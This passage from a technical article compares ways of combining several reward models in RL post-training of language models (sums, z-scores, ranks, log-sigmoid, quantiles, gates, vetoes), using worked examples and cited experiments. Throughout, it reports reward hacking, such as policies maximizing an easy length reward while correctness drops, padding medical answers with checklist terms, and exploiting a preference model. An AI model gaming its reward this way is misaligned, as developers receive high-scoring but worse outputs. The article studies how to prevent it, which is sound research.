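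### Counting criteria is different from requiring all of them

Each of Fu and colleagues' sigmoid rewards is the probability that a response meets one criterion. Expected values add, so the sum of these rewards is the expected number of criteria met.

That can favour a response that almost certainly fails one of them:

| Probabilities | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.049 |
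| 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 | 1.98 | 0.287 |

The sum ranks the first response higher, but the product, whose logarithm is the log-sigmoid sum, gives the second a score nearly six times as high. If the judgements aren't independent, the first response's chance of meeting all three criteria still can't exceed 0.05, while the second's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.66.

Counting the criteria a response meets is the right goal when each criterion is a separate merit and missing one is tolerable. Fan and colleagues' datasets are built around this goal, yet adding sigmoids of the judge's scores did slightly worse on them than adding the raw scores. With Mistral-7B, adding sigmoids ranked 74.6 percent of groups entirely correctly on one dataset and 13.5 percent on the other, compared with 75.3 and 14.9 percent for raw scores.

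Fan and colleagues argue that the sigmoid saturates too early. With a gap of 22 points between responses that meet a criterion and those that don't, most sigmoids are practically 0 or 1. The sum then practically counts the criteria that the judge marks as met, and a confident mistake by the judge can lower it as much as a real failure. The theory assumes that the sigmoid of a score is a believable probability, but this judge's scores were too extreme for that.

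### One group, five ways of adding

The next example applies each sum to one invented group of five responses. The results are calculations, and no model was trained. The two sigmoid columns use the group's medians as references, 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. The highest total in each column is in bold.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Raw sum | Z-scores | Ranks | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
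|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | **7** | **1.44** | 1 | 1.27 | −1.31 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.61 | **2** | **1.46** | **−0.63** |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.15 | −1.44 |
| E | −1 | −4 | −5 | −2.41 | −4 | 0.14 | −6.15 |

B is the only response above both references. A is far more helpful than any other but falls short on harmlessness, while D falls short on helpfulness instead. C exactly matches both references.

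A ranks first whether we add the raw scores or the z-scores. The standard deviations are 3.54 for helpfulness and 2.30 for harmlessness, so after standardizing, one point of harmlessness counts as much as 1.54 points of helpfulness, up from 1. A scores 6 points higher than B on helpfulness and 2 points lower on harmlessness, so a point of harmlessness would have to count as much as more than 3 points of helpfulness for B to rank above A.

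Raising the weight on harmlessness doesn't make B win either. If a developer multiplies the harmlessness scores by m, the totals are 8 − m for A, 2 + m for B and 2m for D. B beats A only if m is above 3 and beats D only if m is below 2, so B never wins. The winner changes directly from A to D at about m = 2.67. A weighted sum of z-scores is also a weighted sum of raw scores, plus a constant, so no weighting of z-scores selects B in this group. On a graph of helpfulness against harmlessness, B lies below the straight line from A to D, so any weighted sum with positive weights gives A or D a higher total than B.

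B wins under ranking because A's helpfulness score of 8 counts only as first place, just as a score of 2.1 would. But this result depends on C. A, B and D tie without C, and A wins if C is replaced by a response scoring 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. Ranking favours responses that place consistently well, which are often but not always the balanced ones.

The log-sigmoid ranks B above A for a different reason. A's probability of beating the reference is 0.999 for helpfulness and 0.27 for harmlessness, so more helpfulness would add almost nothing to its total. At A's scores, a small change in harmlessness affects the total about 800 times as much as an equal change in helpfulness. Even an infinitely helpful answer with A's harmlessness would total −1.31, below B's −0.63.

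These differences matter because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the total reward. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy for the raw sum multiplies the starting policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by 55, while the optimal policy for the log-sigmoid sum halves that ratio.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues' function can favour either A or B, depending on whether the developer transforms one reward or both. Transforming only harmlessness, as in their experiments, with a threshold of 0, gives A a total of 6 and B 2.69. Transforming both rewards, with the medians as thresholds, gives A 0.08 and B 1.39. A would then need a helpfulness score of about 30 to overtake B.

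### Changing the scale or the references

Unlike z-scores and ranks, the log-sigmoid depends on a reward's unit. The next table shows the log-sigmoid sums recomputed first with every harmlessness score divided by 4, and then with the original scores but both references moved.

| Response | Original | Harmlessness divided by 4 | References lowered by 1 | References raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
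| A | −1.31 | **−0.83** | −0.69 | **−4.04** |
| B | **−0.63** | −0.89 | **−0.25** | −4.25 |
| C | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.63 | −6.10 |
| D | −1.44 | −1.79 | −0.74 | −5.33 |
| E | −6.15 | −3.44 | −4.36 | −12.01 |

Dividing the harmlessness scores by 4 makes A the winner under the log-sigmoid transform but leaves the z-score and rank columns of the earlier table unchanged. After the transform, A's 6-point lead in helpfulness is worth 0.31. In harmlessness, A is as far below the reference as B is above it. Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, B's lead is worth exactly that distance, which is 1 with the original scores and 0.25 after the division. B loses once the divisor exceeds 3.2.

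If both reward models are accurate Bradley–Terry models, the log-sigmoid should be sensitive to the scale of their scores. The original scores predict that 88 percent of annotators would find B more harmless than A, while the divided scores predict only 62 percent. A developer can check these predictions against held-out human comparisons. If the scores' unit is arbitrary, so is the choice between A and B.

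The log-sigmoid behaves like a logical AND only if the differences between meeting and failing a criterion are large enough to leave the nearly straight part of the curve around z = 0. If a developer shrinks all the scores towards their references, log σ(z) is close to the line −0.69 + z/2, so adding the transformed scores ranks responses as adding the raw scores does. If the developer instead greatly enlarges the differences from the references, log σ(z) is close to z below the reference and zero above it. The total then measures how far a response falls short, and exceeding the reference on any criterion adds almost nothing.

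Lowering both references by 1 keeps B in first place but moves C above A. C now beats each reference with probability 0.73, while A beats one almost surely and the other with probability 0.5. The product of the two probabilities is 0.53 for C and 0.50 for A. Lowering the references lowers the developer's standard for a good enough response, and C now meets that standard on both criteria. The rank sums don't depend on the references, so they still place A above C, by 1 to 0.

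Raising both references by 3 puts every response below at least one reference, and A wins, even though the transform was supposed to hold it down. B now fails both criteria, and its scores fall on the steep part of the curve, where a point gained on one criterion roughly offsets a point lost on the other. This fits Wang and colleagues' warning that too high a reference cancels the transform's effect.

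### Combining two transforms

A developer might apply one transform after another to try to get a logical AND that doesn't depend on scale. The table shows the totals for A and B under several combinations. The last column gives the winner after the harmlessness scores are divided by 4.

| Combination | A | B | Winner | Winner after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid of raw scores | −1.31 | −0.63 | B | A |
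| Log-sigmoid of z-scores, slope 1 | −1.00 | −1.13 | A | A |
| Log-sigmoid of z-scores, slope 2 | −1.02 | −0.95 | B | B |
| Log-sigmoid, then z-scores | 1.04 | 1.30 | B | B |
| Logarithm of quantiles | −0.92 | −0.45 | B | B |
| Geometric mean of min-max scores | 0.71 | 0.53 | A | A |

**Log-sigmoid of z-scores.** The developer standardizes each reward, multiplies the z-score by a slope k and takes log σ(kz). The result no longer depends on the reward's unknown unit, but it does depend on k, which is arbitrary. A wins at k = 1 and B wins at k = 2, with the switch at about k = 1.7.

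Standardizing also changes what counts as "good enough", because a z-score of zero is the group's mean. A's own score of 8 raises mean helpfulness to 2, so B only just reaches it. E's −4 widens the spread of harmlessness so much that A is just 0.26 standard deviations below the mean. With slope 1, the formula gives A a 44 percent chance of being harmless enough, but this number has no basis in human judgements because z-scores aren't log-odds.

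Applying the log-sigmoid and then standardizing each transformed reward, as in GDPO, selects B at both scales. But when every response meets a criterion, standardizing can restore the reward differences that the log-sigmoid flattened.

**Logarithm of quantiles.** A response's quantile on a reward is the share of reference responses that score the same or lower. The developer adds the logarithms of each response's quantiles, which ranks responses by the product of their quantiles. With the group itself as the reference, A's quantiles are 1 and 0.4, and B's are 0.8 and 0.8. The products are 0.40 and 0.64, so B ranks higher. Like a sum of ranks, the result depends only on the order of the scores.

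Summing log-quantiles penalizes a low score on one criterion more than summing the quantiles themselves. A response with quantiles of 0.99 and 0.45 has a higher sum than one with 0.7 and 0.7 (1.44 versus 1.40), but a lower product (0.45 versus 0.49) and therefore a lower sum of logs. Rising from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69 to the log-quantile, while rising from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.11.

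For a single reward, the log-quantile has an exact connection to best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. A response with quantile q is the best of N if the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability q^(N−1). Ignoring ties, the kept responses therefore follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)=N\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,q(x,y)^{N-1}=N\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(N-1)\log q(x,y)}.$$

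Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this is the optimal policy for the reward log q with a KL penalty of β = 1/(N − 1). They train a policy to imitate best-of-N directly, so it needs only one sample per prompt. Balashankar and colleagues also note that using the logarithm of their calibrated reward recovers this objective.

With several criteria, summing the log-quantiles multiplies the factors q₁^(N−1), q₂^(N−1) and so on. A developer could in principle sample from the resulting policy by drawing a response from the starting model, comparing it with N − 1 fresh responses on helpfulness and another N − 1 on harmlessness, and keeping it only if it wins every comparison. In best-of-N on a combined score, by contrast, a large enough lead in helpfulness can decide the outcome. In the example, B's probability relative to A's rises by a factor of 1.6 for N = 2 and about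 27 for N = 8.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile resists reward hacking because it penalizes bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones and because it ignores the scale of the reward. Their method uses one reward at a time, so it doesn't test adding transformed rewards together.

The log-quantile still doesn't reflect whether a difference in scores is trivial or disastrous. In the earlier group of four with nearly equal helpfulness scores, the extremely harmful response has quantiles of 1 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness. Their product is 0.25, which is below the 0.375 of the two middle responses but equal to that of the most harmless response. A response that scores below every stored reference has a quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the developer also has to set a floor.

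**Geometric means.** The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. It ranks responses in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, so the geometric mean of the probabilities in the log-sigmoid example is also highest for B. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules with several required properties, uses a geometric mean as a smooth approximation to the minimum.

A geometric mean favours balanced responses only if a score of zero means real failure. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), ByteDance's system for choosing which items an e-commerce app displays, rescales each objective before taking the mean, so that the worst candidate in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1, with a floor of 0.0001. With equal weights, applying this to the five responses gives A scores of 1 and 0.5 and B scores of 0.33 and 0.83. A wins because E is so harmful that A's harmlessness reward of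 −1 is rescaled to 0.5. Without E, A is the most harmful response, so its harmlessness score falls to the floor and B wins.

In ByteDance's tests, the geometric mean did better than GDPO on two of three objectives. By the reward model's own estimate, it improved on the existing system by 31 percent for orders and 29 percent for sales value, compared with 25 and 11 percent for GDPO. GDPO did better on clicks, with a gain of 15 percent compared with 8. The results varied considerably from day to day. The two methods also scale the rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying rewards.

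*FACES* (2026) compares the rules more directly, though it does not train a policy on each one. It combined five scores for replies in emotional support conversations and selected the top quarter, 457 candidates, under each rule. The candidates selected by the ordinary average included 11 critical failures (2.4 percent), while those selected by the geometric mean or the minimum included none. With the geometric mean, average quality fell slightly, from 0.325 to 0.313 for strategy and from 0.328 to 0.317 for outcome.

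### Standardizing the total

GRPO standardizes the final total however the developer transformed the separate rewards. This can't change which response ranks highest, because subtracting the same mean from every total and dividing by the same positive standard deviation preserves their order. GDPO's last step, which rescales the whole batch, also preserves the order. A developer can therefore use a log-sigmoid sum with GRPO, and B will still rank higher.

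Standardizing does change how strongly training favours each response:

| Response | Advantage, log-sigmoid sum | Advantage, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| E | −1.77 | −1.64 |

Both columns use the same probabilities and give the same order. With the log-sigmoid sum, E's very low total accounts for most of the spread, so the model mainly learns to avoid E. The geometric mean compresses differences at the low end, so B stands out more. In both cases A gets a positive advantage despite failing on harmlessness, because E lowers the group's mean. Discouraging A would take a fixed threshold or a gate, even when the sum ranks B first.

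### What each transform keeps, discards and favours

The entries assume equal weights. The last column refers to the five-response group with its original scores and references.

| Transform before adding | Keeps | Discards | Favours | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All distances, in each model's own unit | Nothing | High scores on the reward that varies most | A |
| Z-score | Relative distances within the group | Offset, unit, absolute level and original spread | A high average, even with one failure | A |
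| Rank in the group | Order | All distances and the absolute level | Good places on most criteria | B |
| Calibrated reward | Order and standing against stored references | Distances between scores | Beating many references on average | B |
| Centered sigmoid | Distances near the reference | Distances far above and far below it | Meeting as many criteria as possible | B |
| Centered log-sigmoid | Distances below the reference | Distances far above it | Meeting every criterion, if scores are in log-odds | B |
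| Log-quantile | Order, with most weight on low places | Distances between scores | Avoiding a low place on any criterion | B |

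## Weights, gates and checks for a normalized sum

The comparisons of transforms have so far mostly used equal weights. A developer who cares more about correctness than brevity would normally give correctness a larger weight. The effect of that weight depends on the transform applied first.

### What a weight means after each transform

The last column assumes that helpfulness has a weight of 1 and harmlessness a weight of 2.

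| Transform | The weight multiplies | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Points of raw score | One point of harmlessness offsets two of helpfulness |
| Z-score | Standard deviations in the group | One standard deviation offsets two |
| Rank | Places in the group | One place offsets two |
| Calibrated reward | Share of references beaten | Ten percentage points offset twenty |
| Centered sigmoid | Probability of meeting the criterion | Harmlessness counts as two criteria |
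| Centered log-sigmoid | Logarithm of that probability | The total uses the square of that probability |

After standardization, the same weights imply different tradeoffs between the raw rewards on different prompts, because the tradeoff depends on each reward's spread in the group. GDPO's final division also cancels any factor common to all the weights, so only their ratios matter.

With ranks, a large enough weight gives one reward strict priority over another. Two responses in a group of eight can differ by at most seven places, so if harmlessness has more than seven times the weight of helpfulness, helpfulness decides only between responses that tie on harmlessness. No fixed weight guarantees this for raw scores, which have no upper limit.

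With the log-sigmoid, weights become exponents, so the total is log(p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂). This is the log-probability of meeting both criteria only if both weights are 1. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the transform, therefore had a reason to keep the weights equal and adjust the references instead. A higher reference changes what counts as good enough, but the total still represents a logical AND.

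A larger weight and a higher reference also affect different responses. This table shows the slope of the log-sigmoid term.

| Score, relative to the original reference | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 1, reference raised by 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points below | 0.95 | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| At the reference | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 points above | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Far above the reference, log σ(z) is close to −e^(−z), so raising the reference by log 2, or 0.69, has nearly the same effect as doubling the weight. Far below it, the slope is already near 1, and raising the reference barely changes it. A higher reference therefore maintains the incentive to improve on a criterion that responses already meet, without making failures on it count for more than failures on other criteria. If a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one, the developer needs to give harmlessness a larger weight.

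### Why halving a weight can change almost nothing

In their mathematics experiment with the 7B model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on the length reward. In other runs, they gave the length reward only for correct answers. Each cell shows GDPO's accuracy on AIME, then the percentage of overlong responses.

| Length weight | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
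|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4 percent, and 85.6 percent of its responses were overlong. Halving the length weight raised the overlong share only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. With GRPO, the same change also raised it only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 percent, and the share reached 4.9 percent at a weight of 0.25.

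Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much the two rewards differ in difficulty. A short answer is much easier to write than a correct one, so the model maximizes the length reward first, whatever its weight. In the training curves, the length reward rose to nearly its maximum while correctness dropped.

With GDPO, standardization adds a second reason. In the earlier group of 16, half the answers were correct and one was too long. If the overlong answer is a correct one, these are the sums of weighted z-scores before GDPO's final rescaling:

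| Answer | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.5 | Length weight 0.25 | Length reward for correct answers only, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| Correct, too long | −2.78 | −0.91 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, short | −0.72 | −0.84 | −0.91 | −1.82 |

Even at a weight of 0.5, the correct but overlong answer ranks below the wrong ones, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the penalty for a rare violation. The correct answer ranks above them only at a lower weight, which fits the clearer effect Liu and colleagues saw at 0.25.

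This explanation doesn't apply to GRPO, which standardizes the total instead. But when all the answers in a group are wrong, only length varies, so standardizing the total cancels the weight on length, as it cancelled the side reward's coefficient in Wang's ALFWorld runs.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

The remedy that Liu and colleagues recommend is to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one:

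$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a gate, a response receives the easier reward only if its score on the harder criterion reaches a threshold. With equal weights, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The AIME exam had only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain is between one and two problems. Across all five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 68.8 to 70.4 percent and the overlong share from 0.2 to 4.9 percent.

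More answers are overlong, probably because a wrong answer no longer gains anything from being short. When every answer in a group is wrong, both rewards are zero for all of them, so training can't favour the shortest one the way it did in Yu's experiments.

Conditioning also increases the influence of correctness. If every answer in a group is short, the two rewards are identical and correctness counts twice. This can't fully explain the gain, though. Cutting the unconditional length weight to 0.25 gave correctness even more relative weight, but AIME accuracy reached only 54.7 percent.

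Liu and colleagues report that changing the weight has a more predictable effect with the conditional reward. That holds for GRPO, whose share of overlong responses on AIME rose steadily from 29.2 to 51.2 percent as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, nearly all of the change happened between 1 and 0.75, so the weight still didn't give smooth control.

### Gating a sum on essential criteria

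A *gate* withholds some or all of the reward unless a response meets a requirement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct evidence that the rule for combining criteria matters more than their weights. It trained a 4B model on medical questions using the same checklists under different combining rules. A language model then judged responses for coverage, the score on criteria written for each case (the kind used in training), and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote.

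| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups merged into one | 36.9 | 33.5 |

A group earns its reward only if all its criteria hold. A failure clause names something that voids the group's reward, such as delaying urgent care. Changing the weights did not improve appropriateness, while grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But none of the trained models scored close to the untrained one, because the reward still adds up across groups and extra material still raises it. A single overall score for the unchanged checklist also reached 36.7, so the result is stronger evidence against adding separate criterion scores than for a strict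 AND.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gates a weighted sum on essential criteria, for a model that answers questions about images. It first rescales each criterion's scores within the group. The new scores run from 0 to 1 if some responses fall below a threshold and others exceed it, from 0 to 0.5 if every response fails, and from 0.5 to 1 if every response passes. Unlike z-scores, these scores distinguish a group of failures from a group of successes. The gate then sets the sum to zero if one essential score is below 0.5 or if two lie between 0.5 and 1.

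Applying the gate to rescaled scores can reject good responses and pass bad ones. Suppose three responses score (1.00, 0.90), (0.90, 1.00) and (0.95, 0.95) on two essential criteria, and all of these scores pass the threshold. Rescaling turns them into (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Only the third response has both scores between 0.5 and 1, so it alone gets zero. If all responses instead fail the only essential criterion by different amounts, the response that comes closest to passing gets 0.5 and passes the gate. Pass/fail checks avoid both problems, as would applying the gate to the original scores.

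The method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, with three training sets. The comparison changes the criteria, the rescaling and the gate together, so it doesn't measure what the gate contributes.

### Multiplying by the essential scores

*FACES* trains a model to reply to distressed people. It averages three scores for understanding the person's situation, then multiplies the average by a score for the support strategy and a score for the final reply. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so the product can't exceed the lowest factor.

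In the offline comparison described earlier, this gated rule, the minimum and the geometric mean all selected no critical failures, while 2.4 percent of the linear average's selections were critical failures. The gated rule's selections also had the highest mean scores for strategy and for the final reply, each about 0.02 above the linear average's.

The definition of failure favours the gate, because a candidate fails if its strategy or reply score is in the bottom quarter, and the gate multiplies those two scores. The linear rule's 11 failures also scored lower than the gated selection on three measures that don't come from the same judge, but only by 3 to 9 percent.

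The comparison also pools candidates from 369 prompts, while training compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, a critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9 percent of groups under the linear rule and 11.1 percent under the gated rule. No rule for combining scores can help when every response in the group is a failure.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a smoother gate for a search agent. The original reward, described earlier, added points for good conduct (grounding, minus penalties) to F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma replaced the sum with

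$$\text{total}=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{grounding}-\text{penalties}).$$

The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a correct answer. According to Verma, this stopped the reward hacking.

A smooth gate is useful because it still gives a partly correct answer some reward for good conduct. Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is no advantage for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which don't differentiate the reward.

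The formula also cancels the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so an agent that searches twenty times and then fails receives no penalty for the searches. If the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than 1.37 points, a correct answer scores below zero, which is lower than the score for a completely wrong one. A developer should cap the penalties below that level.

### Vetoing one reward

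*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds its gate and veto to a sum of three rewards: a learned preference score, a checklist of requested content and a checklist against unwanted additions. The method standardizes each reward over the current batch and gives it a weight of 1.

The gate applies the reward that discourages unwanted additions only to prompts that call for strict adherence. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style doesn't qualify, because adding flowers is a legitimate choice. A language model labels the prompts in advance. Its split between strict and other prompts matched human labels on 89.5 percent of 400 prompts.

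The veto responds to known ways of fooling the preference model, such as photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon. If a detector finds one, v = 1, and the preference z-score becomes

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0).$$

Positive z-scores become zero and negative ones are unchanged, so the policy gets no extra reward for avoiding the exploit that the detectors are meant to catch.

The other two rewards can still compensate for a veto. An image with z-scores of 1.5 for preference and 1.0 for requested content keeps a total of 1.0 after the veto, while an image that isn't vetoed, with z-scores of 0.3 and 0.4, gets 0.7. Standardizing over the batch can also make the veto ineffective. If all the images for one prompt score below the batch's mean preference, none has a positive z-score and the veto does nothing. A preference model's arbitrary per-prompt offset could cause this even when the images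 are good. Standardizing within each prompt would prevent it, because the highest-scoring image would have a positive z-score unless all scores were equal.

In human comparisons of images on a public leaderboard, the trained FLUX.2-dev model scored 69 points above its base model. Ideogram-4's score rose from 1204 to 1224 after training, but the trained model's score has a margin of error of 13 points. The full recipe also averages the weights of several trained models, so these gains don't show what the gate or veto adds.

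### When nearly every response fails the gate

If every response in a group gets zero, the group provides no learning signal. If each response passes the gate independently with probability q, all G responses fail with probability (1 − q)^G. For groups of eight, this probability is 43 percent at q = 0.10, 66 percent at q = 0.05 and 92 percent at q = 0.01.

Stricter rules make it more common for all responses in a group to get the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into one group, this happened in about two thirds of the response groups. In *FACES*, the average reward was 0.432 under the linear rule and 0.035 under the gated one.

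Partial credit can preserve some signal. In the medical experiment, grading each group of criteria on four levels gave an appropriateness score of 36.3, close to the 36.8 from pass/fail grading. *FACES* warms up by training on the sum of a format reward and the reply score, then adds the gate.

It also gates the advantages. It ranks each of the five scores within the group and applies each rank to the part of the response that the score concerns. It then multiplies positive advantages by a number between 0.1 and 1 that grows with the response's gated reward. Even if all the gated rewards are zero, the better parts keep a tenth of their positive advantage. This preserves a learning signal but also reinforces the least bad of several failures.

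### Four checks, in order

**1. Best-of-k selection from stored responses.** The developer samples, say, 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scores them with every reward model. Each candidate sum then selects one response per prompt, and people or a separate judge decide which of the selected responses meet every criterion. They should also count the prompts with at least one stored response that meets every criterion, since no sum can succeed on more prompts than that. With 200 prompts, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small difference between sums is weak evidence that one is better.

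This check tests only which response ranks first, and stored responses may not contain exploits that the policy will discover later. Editing responses can expose some of these exploits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3. A paraphrase changed each reward by about 1 point, which gives a rough estimate of the noise.

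**2. Correlation between each reward and the advantage.** The developer computes this correlation within each group, after applying weights and gates, then averages it over the groups where the reward varies. If the rewards are standardized and uncorrelated, the expected correlation for reward i is wᵢ/√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which gives 0.89 and 0.45 for two rewards with weights of 1 and 0.5. With five equally weighted rewards, the correlation for correctness would be only 0.45. Verma blames correlated rewards and a diluted correctness signal for the failed attempts to standardize rewards separately.

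**3. Ties and near-zero spreads.** For each reward and for the gated total, the developer records the share of groups in which all scores are equal. Scoring the same responses twice shows how much a judge's scores vary by chance. If a group's spread is no larger than that, it is mostly noise, and standardization would enlarge it. A reward model that always gives the same response the same score needs a different test, such as scoring paraphrases.

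**4. Tracking the joint pass rate during training can reveal a decline that an average hides.** The joint pass rate is the share of responses to held-out prompts that meet every criterion. If the pass rate for helpfulness rises from 60 to 95 percent while the rate for harmlessness falls from 60 to 45 percent, their average rises from 60 to 70 percent, but the joint pass rate can't exceed 45 percent. The average standardized advantage can't replace this measure because it is always zero.

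The developer should start checking early, because in a retrained version of the medical experiment the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Changes in behaviour can give an even earlier warning. In Verma's failed runs, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, though that threshold comes from one agent.

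| Check | Warning sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Best of k | A sum often misses responses that meet every criterion | Try a log-sigmoid sum, or gate on the criterion that fails most |
| | Few prompts have such a response | Use easier prompts, partial credit or a warm-up before adding a gate |
| Correlation | One reward is near 1 and the others near 0 | Standardize the rewards or put them on a common fixed scale |
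| | Two overlapping rewards dominate a third | Merge them or split one weight between them |
| | A reward's correlation is negative | Raise its weight, or make it a gate if it is a requirement |
| Ties and spreads | The spread is no larger than the scoring noise | Set a floor on the standard deviation or use fixed constants |
| | Most gated totals are identical | Soften the gate or sample larger groups |
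| | Tied scores get different ranks | Give them their average rank |
| Training | Rewards rise while the joint pass rate falls | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the rule for combining rewards |
| | An easy reward peaks while a harder one falls | Pay the easy reward only when the response meets the harder criterion |
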